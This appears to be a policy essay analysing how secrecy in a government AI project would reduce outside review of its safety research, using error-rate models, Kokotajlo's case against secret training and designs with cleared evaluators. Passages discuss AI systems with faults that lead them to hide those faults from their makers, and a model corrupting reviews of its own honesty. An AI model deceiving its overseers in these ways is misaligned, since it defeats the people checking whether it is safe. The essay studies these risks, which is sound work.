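On December 2 the NSA and several technology companies announced that one or more important encryption protocols were weaker than people had believed, which prompted Google and Mozilla to move faster toward stronger methods. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses, and that these posed no immediate threat. Economists would normally count this duplicated work as a cost of secrecy, but it also gave the companies independent evidence that the older protocols were weak. A central project that gave the problem to a single team would not have this independent evidence.

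### What a project would keep secret

President Obama's 2009 executive order lets officials classify scientific matters related to national security, including the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems. It bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security, but a government building AI as a strategic weapon would see a connection in most research on that AI. A project would probably keep at least four kinds of information secret.

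The model's weights would be the first thing to classify, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Keeping them secret does little harm to tests that only require asking the model questions, but it does more harm to research on the model's internal workings, because scientists doing that research have to read the numbers the model computes as it runs.

Training methods would also be secret, since a rival could use them to build a similar model. But reviewers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does without knowing these methods. If a model passes an honesty test, for example, reviewers have to know whether its developers trained it on similar questions.

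Findings about dangerous capabilities are harder to divide into public and secret parts. A report that a model can help someone make a pathogen is a warning, and the full test record might also contain instructions for making one. Officials could publish the score and keep the questions secret, but Epoch AI did much the same with its mathematics problems, and some of the errors in them lasted nineteen months.

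Findings about a model's weaknesses include jailbreaks, or ways of getting past its safeguards. In June 2026 the government restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a jailbreak. The Cairo Review reports that officials gave no evidence or specifics, and that Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Outsiders could not tell who was right. Officials apparently learned of the problem from Amazon's cloud business, which is outside both the government and Anthropic.

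Derivative classification would spread secrecy from these four subjects to others. A paper on a harmless monitoring technique would become secret if it included a secret test score. AI research has no born-secret rule like the one for nuclear weapons data, so outsiders could still study public models and publish what they found. A clearance requirement for AI research in private companies would limit that freedom.

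### How many reviewers would be left

Nobody keeps a register of safety researchers, so the share of reviewers a project would lose is easier to estimate than the number. American agencies normally give clearances only to citizens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* reports that, by some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. That figure is a rough guide to who could get a clearance, because it is based on where people took their first degrees, and some have since become Americans. It also leaves out Indian, British and other foreign researchers, who would need exemptions. Screening might exclude some Americans too, since Harris and Harris warn that Chinese intelligence uses US citizens with family or financial ties to China.

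The Manhattan Project relied partly on foreign scientists, so a "Manhattan Project for AI" that cleared only American citizens would have stricter citizenship rules than the original.

Clearances also take time. According to AI Frontiers, a standard background check takes months or even years, while the June order gives the government up to 30 days with a new model. If testers learn on the first day that they need a virologist, they will have to find one who already has a clearance.

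Some researchers would refuse to join the project. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would go to a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND Corporation study of AI security, thought most staff could work under less strict conditions. Most work at AI labs does not require reading the weights of the most advanced model, so the strictest rules could cover only small groups.

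Testers with security clearances also need equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in May 2026 a chip shortage was keeping the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks.

If half of 1,000 outside reviewers could not get a clearance and 30 percent of the rest agreed to join, 150 would remain. If compartments let each of them see a third of the results, about 50 people could check any one result. The AI Frontiers figure gives some support for the assumption about clearances, but the other two assumptions are guesses.

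### How many flawed results would survive

Let f be the share of results that are flawed at first, a the share of those flaws that insiders catch, and b the share of the rest that outsiders catch. The share of all results that stay flawed is:

f × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Suppose that a fifth of results are flawed, insiders catch half of the flaws, and outsiders catch half of the rest. Then 5 percent of all results stay flawed. The detection formula implies that if only 15 percent of the outsiders remained, they would catch about 10 percent of the flaws that insiders missed instead of 50. The share of results that stay flawed would rise to 9 percent. If insiders caught 80 percent of flaws, that share would rise from 2 to 3.6 percent. It grows by a factor of 1.8 in both cases because losing outsiders has the same proportional effect however good the insiders are.

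Data can replace some of these assumptions. Brodeur and colleagues found coding errors in about a quarter of economics and political science papers, and up to 15 percent of the papers' claims could not be reproduced. Journals had already reviewed these papers, so the figures are estimates of f × (1 − a), the share still flawed after the first check. Nobody has measured b for safety research. The closest substitute is a finding by de Rassenfosse and colleagues that citations fell 41 percent when secrecy hid the work that built on a published patent. If the number of reviewers fell by the same proportion, b would drop from 50 to about 34 percent.

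| Basis for the first two inputs | Still flawed if outsiders catch 50% | If they catch 34% | If they catch 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 20% flawed, insiders catch 50% | 5% | 6.6% | 9% |
| Assumed: 20% flawed, insiders catch 80% | 2% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Claims that could not be reproduced (up to 15%) | up to 7.5% | up to 9.9% | up to 13.5% |
| Papers with coding errors (about 25%) | 12.5% | 16.5% | 22.5% |

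The last two rows come from social science, and many of the coding errors did not change a paper's conclusions. These figures suggest the rough size of the problem, but they do not predict the error rate in AI research.

The calculation could exaggerate the loss because it treats a cleared reviewer as no more effective than an outside reader. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, auditors did much better with the working files than with the manuscript alone. A cleared reviewer who reads everything for a month might easily be worth seven casual readers, which would make up for the missing 85 percent.

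Outsiders can't test the strongest unreleased models today, so they may already catch few of the flaws in research on those models. If they now catch 20 percent of the remaining flaws, a drop to 10 percent would raise the share of flawed results only from 8 to 9 percent. Secrecy would do much more damage to research on methods and public models, which anyone can read now.

#### Why shared blind spots make it worse

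A classified project would probably choose cleared reviewers who had worked at the same few companies as its own staff. Suppose 100 results are flawed, 50 obviously and 50 subtly, and the staff catch 90 percent of the obvious flaws and 10 percent of the subtle ones. That leaves 5 obvious flaws and 45 subtle ones. Outside reviewers with different training, who catch half of each kind, would find 25 of the remaining 50. Reviewers with the same training as the staff would find only 9, even though either group would have caught 50 of the original 100. The project could therefore lose most of the benefit of a second review without cutting the number of reviewers.

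Insiders may also miss more false reassurances about a model than false alarms. A false alarm delays the project, so people have a reason to look hard for the mistake, while a false reassurance lets everyone continue. Suppose 20 results are flawed, half of them false alarms and half false reassurances, and insiders catch 80 percent of the false alarms and 20 percent of the false reassurances. They catch half the errors overall, but 8 of the 10 they miss make the model look safer than it is. Kantrowitz's "cherished" errors would be common in a race, when leaders badly want to hear that the next model is ready.

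### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the best-known case against a secret project in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to hide it for longer, fearing a public backlash, faster rivals and government intervention. He also expected them to tell the White House, partly so that officials would treat any whistleblower as a traitor.

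If the project were classified, a few dozen people would have to decide whether the newest systems were *aligned*, meaning that they had the goals their makers intended. A similarly small group would read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo distinguished faults that stay visible from faults that cause an AI system to hide them from its makers. Even one hidden fault in a very capable system could be catastrophic. He thought the most likely outcome was a project whose leaders wrongly believed that their systems were aligned.

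Kokotajlo proposes keeping the model weights from terrorists but telling the public what the newest systems can do. The developer would also publish a *safety case*, a written argument that the system is safe enough, and let its employees criticize it in public. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get remote access, under heavy monitoring, to every model in internal use. He estimated that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to safety research.

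Even the low end of his range would make a large difference. If each reviewer has a 1 percent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is 26 percent with 30 reviewers and 95 percent with 300. Tens of thousands more would help mainly with flaws that only a rare specialist can see. In open AI research, however, few people try to refute each other's results, so many of the 10,000 might use the models for their own projects instead. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that a small, biased group would still make the decisions, although it would hear more views.

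One of his examples supports closed review. Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. A small secret group correctly calculated that the test was safe. Kokotajlo replied that the physicists could calculate the risk. No known laws of cognition predict what goals a large AI model will develop in training, and researchers are only beginning to learn how to measure those goals afterward. His argument is therefore stronger where safety depends on judgment than where it depends on established science.

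He said he was not confident in his conclusions, and he had changed his mind once. He used to think openness would speed up a race, but later decided rivals would be racing about as hard as they could anyway.

### Theft, misuse and racing

Harris and Harris worry mainly about theft. They report a running joke at one company that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. They also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found it may be impossible to protect model weights from a determined foreign government without help from one's own. Much of Harris and Harris's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, so readers can't check it, but the danger is plausible.

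Kokotajlo replied that Chinese intelligence would probably learn about an American project anyway, as Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not. That is a better argument for publishing safety cases than for relaxing security around weights, because a spy who knows that a model exists still can't run it without its weights. But publishing safety methods can also help a rival, since some of them, such as techniques that make a model follow instructions, make it both safer and more useful. Remote access is risky too. AI Frontiers notes that outsiders can train a copy on a model's answers and have extracted parts of a model by querying it.

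Harris and Harris also found a problem with the present system that a government project might solve. A former researcher told them that the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs", and that officials were not even allowed to talk to people who worked there. Competing companies also hide their strongest models from each other. If a merged project let their researchers read one another's files, insiders would catch more mistakes. In the earlier example, where 5 percent of results were flawed at the start, insiders would have to catch 72 percent of flaws instead of 50 to make up for losing the outsiders. The wartime radar program benefited from this kind of sharing, but compartments would prevent it.

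Secrecy also limits misuse. A published jailbreak can help a criminal immediately, and developers may need weeks to fix it. That risk justifies a delay, and companies that find software flaws often wait for a repair before publishing the details. The risk is a weaker reason for permanent secrecy. The TETRA radios kept their short key for more than twenty years, which left buyers exposed. Officials can also announce that a weakness exists without explaining how to exploit it, as the NSA and the companies did for encryption in December.

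Openness might also speed up a race by showing rivals what is possible. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that secrecy would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters's sources said that the cryptography pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Altman disagreed, saying the government was right to decide "who sees what when". He runs one of the companies that agreed to pause, so he had some reason to defend the arrangement, but his company also lost research because of the restrictions.

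Both sides have a point about cryptography. Foreign researchers will probably find a real weakness eventually, but keeping it secret for a few months may give banks and browsers enough time to change their encryption. Findings about how to keep AI systems under control are different, because the United States would usually benefit if its rivals used them too.

### Three designs

The table compares three ways a government could combine secrecy and review, along with a combination of two of them. It uses the earlier assumptions that a fifth of results are flawed and that insiders catch half of the flaws. It also assumes that 60 percent of results concern methods and 40 percent concern the secret model.

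| Design | Share of remaining flaws that others catch | Results still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything secret | 10% | 9% |
| Methods open, weights and model results secret | 50% for methods, 10% for the model | 6.6% |
| Everything secret, with independent cleared evaluators | 30% | 7% |
| Methods open, with cleared evaluators for the model | 50% for methods, 30% for the model | 5.8% |

The 30 percent figure for cleared evaluators is a guess. Under the detection formula, it would be right only if they supplied about half as much effective scrutiny as the whole open field.

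Keeping everything secret is the easiest design to run because nobody has to decide which findings are safe to publish. It also protects best against leaks, but it excludes the most reviewers.

Publishing the methods but keeping the finished model secret would let critics examine most new ideas, much as Seitz's task force proposed for weapons in 1970. But outsiders would have to test the methods on weaker public models, and a method that works there may fail on a stronger secret one. The project's staff would have to tell outsiders about such failures, at least in general terms. If staff kept every failure secret because it revealed a weakness in the model, many published methods would look better than they were.

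*Cleared evaluators* could check results on the secret model itself. To help them, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that project staff report to the board and to separate audit and risk teams at regular intervals, after each set increase in training computation, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Under the proposal, emergency warnings would travel through a system like CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Each objection would lead to a formal decision, and a representative would speak for objectors to keep them anonymous. Roy Woodruff had no such procedure at Livermore when his director preferred that he not send his corrections about the X-ray laser.

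Even with speed and formal channels, evaluators may not be independent, because a board of insiders could share the blind spots or hopes of the project's staff. JASON protected its independence by choosing its own members, but its sponsors could withhold its reports. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better in this respect, since METR may publish its conclusions and comment on the redactions. A government project would probably need Congress to write similar rights into law, because a cleared evaluator who published against an agency's wishes could face prosecution.

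### AI reviewers and computer-checked proofs

A secret project could partly make up for its shortage of reviewers with AI systems, which need no background checks. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of 100 planted errors. If insiders with such a system caught 71 percent of flaws, 5.2 percent of results would stay flawed even with few outside reviewers, close to the 5 percent in the open example. Open researchers can use the same systems, which would lower their figure to 2.9 percent. The share of flawed results would then still be 1.8 times as high in secret research as in open research.

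AI reviewers would probably be worse at reviewing safety research than at finding planted errors. Litvak's systems had trouble detecting missing information, and extra runs of the same model found nothing new. A classified project may also have few different models on its secure network. If the project used its newest model to review evidence about that model's honesty, any fault that led the model to deceive its makers could also corrupt the review.

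AI reviewers could help find copies of a known mistake. When a number in a secret report turns out to be wrong, a system with access to every compartment could find all the documents that repeat it and alert their owners, without showing anyone the other compartments. People have great trouble doing this under need-to-know rules. The system would also be a tempting target for spies, because it could read everything.

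Computer-checked proofs can replace more of the trust outsiders normally place in a reviewer. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks and published the result as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People who check a Lean proof only have to confirm that the opening statement expresses the claim, that the proof uses no extra assumptions, and that the checking program works. They do not have to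 understand how its author found it or trust the author's employer.

A secret project could publish proofs of this kind about some of its safeguards. It might prove that the software isolating a model from the Internet blocks every connection its designers listed. Outsiders could check the proof without seeing the model. The proof would not cover a password someone had left within the model's reach, or a route the designers had not thought to list. Specialists would still have to ask whether the formal statement matched the real danger, as Blaze did when he examined the Clipper chip beyond its Skipjack cipher.

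Most important safety claims about AI models rest on tests rather than proofs. No one has a formal definition of an honest model that covers all the situations it will meet, so researchers test samples of behavior and argue that the results will hold elsewhere. Outsiders need the model, the test and the records to recheck such a claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting the outputs of AI systems "entirely on the basis of institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". If a classified project reported only the outcome of an experiment, outsiders would have to accept it on that kind of faith.

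A government AI project could slightly reduce the harm that classification does to its safety research. Outside researchers could submit tests for cleared staff to run, although they would have to trust the staff to run them properly. Staff could also publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from an experiment's records, on the day each experiment finished. When the government declassified the records, anyone could recompute the hash and check that nobody had changed them, as staff did with some reports in Stargate, the US remote-viewing program. The hash would not help anyone find errors while the records were secret, or show whether staff had left out an experiment that went badly.
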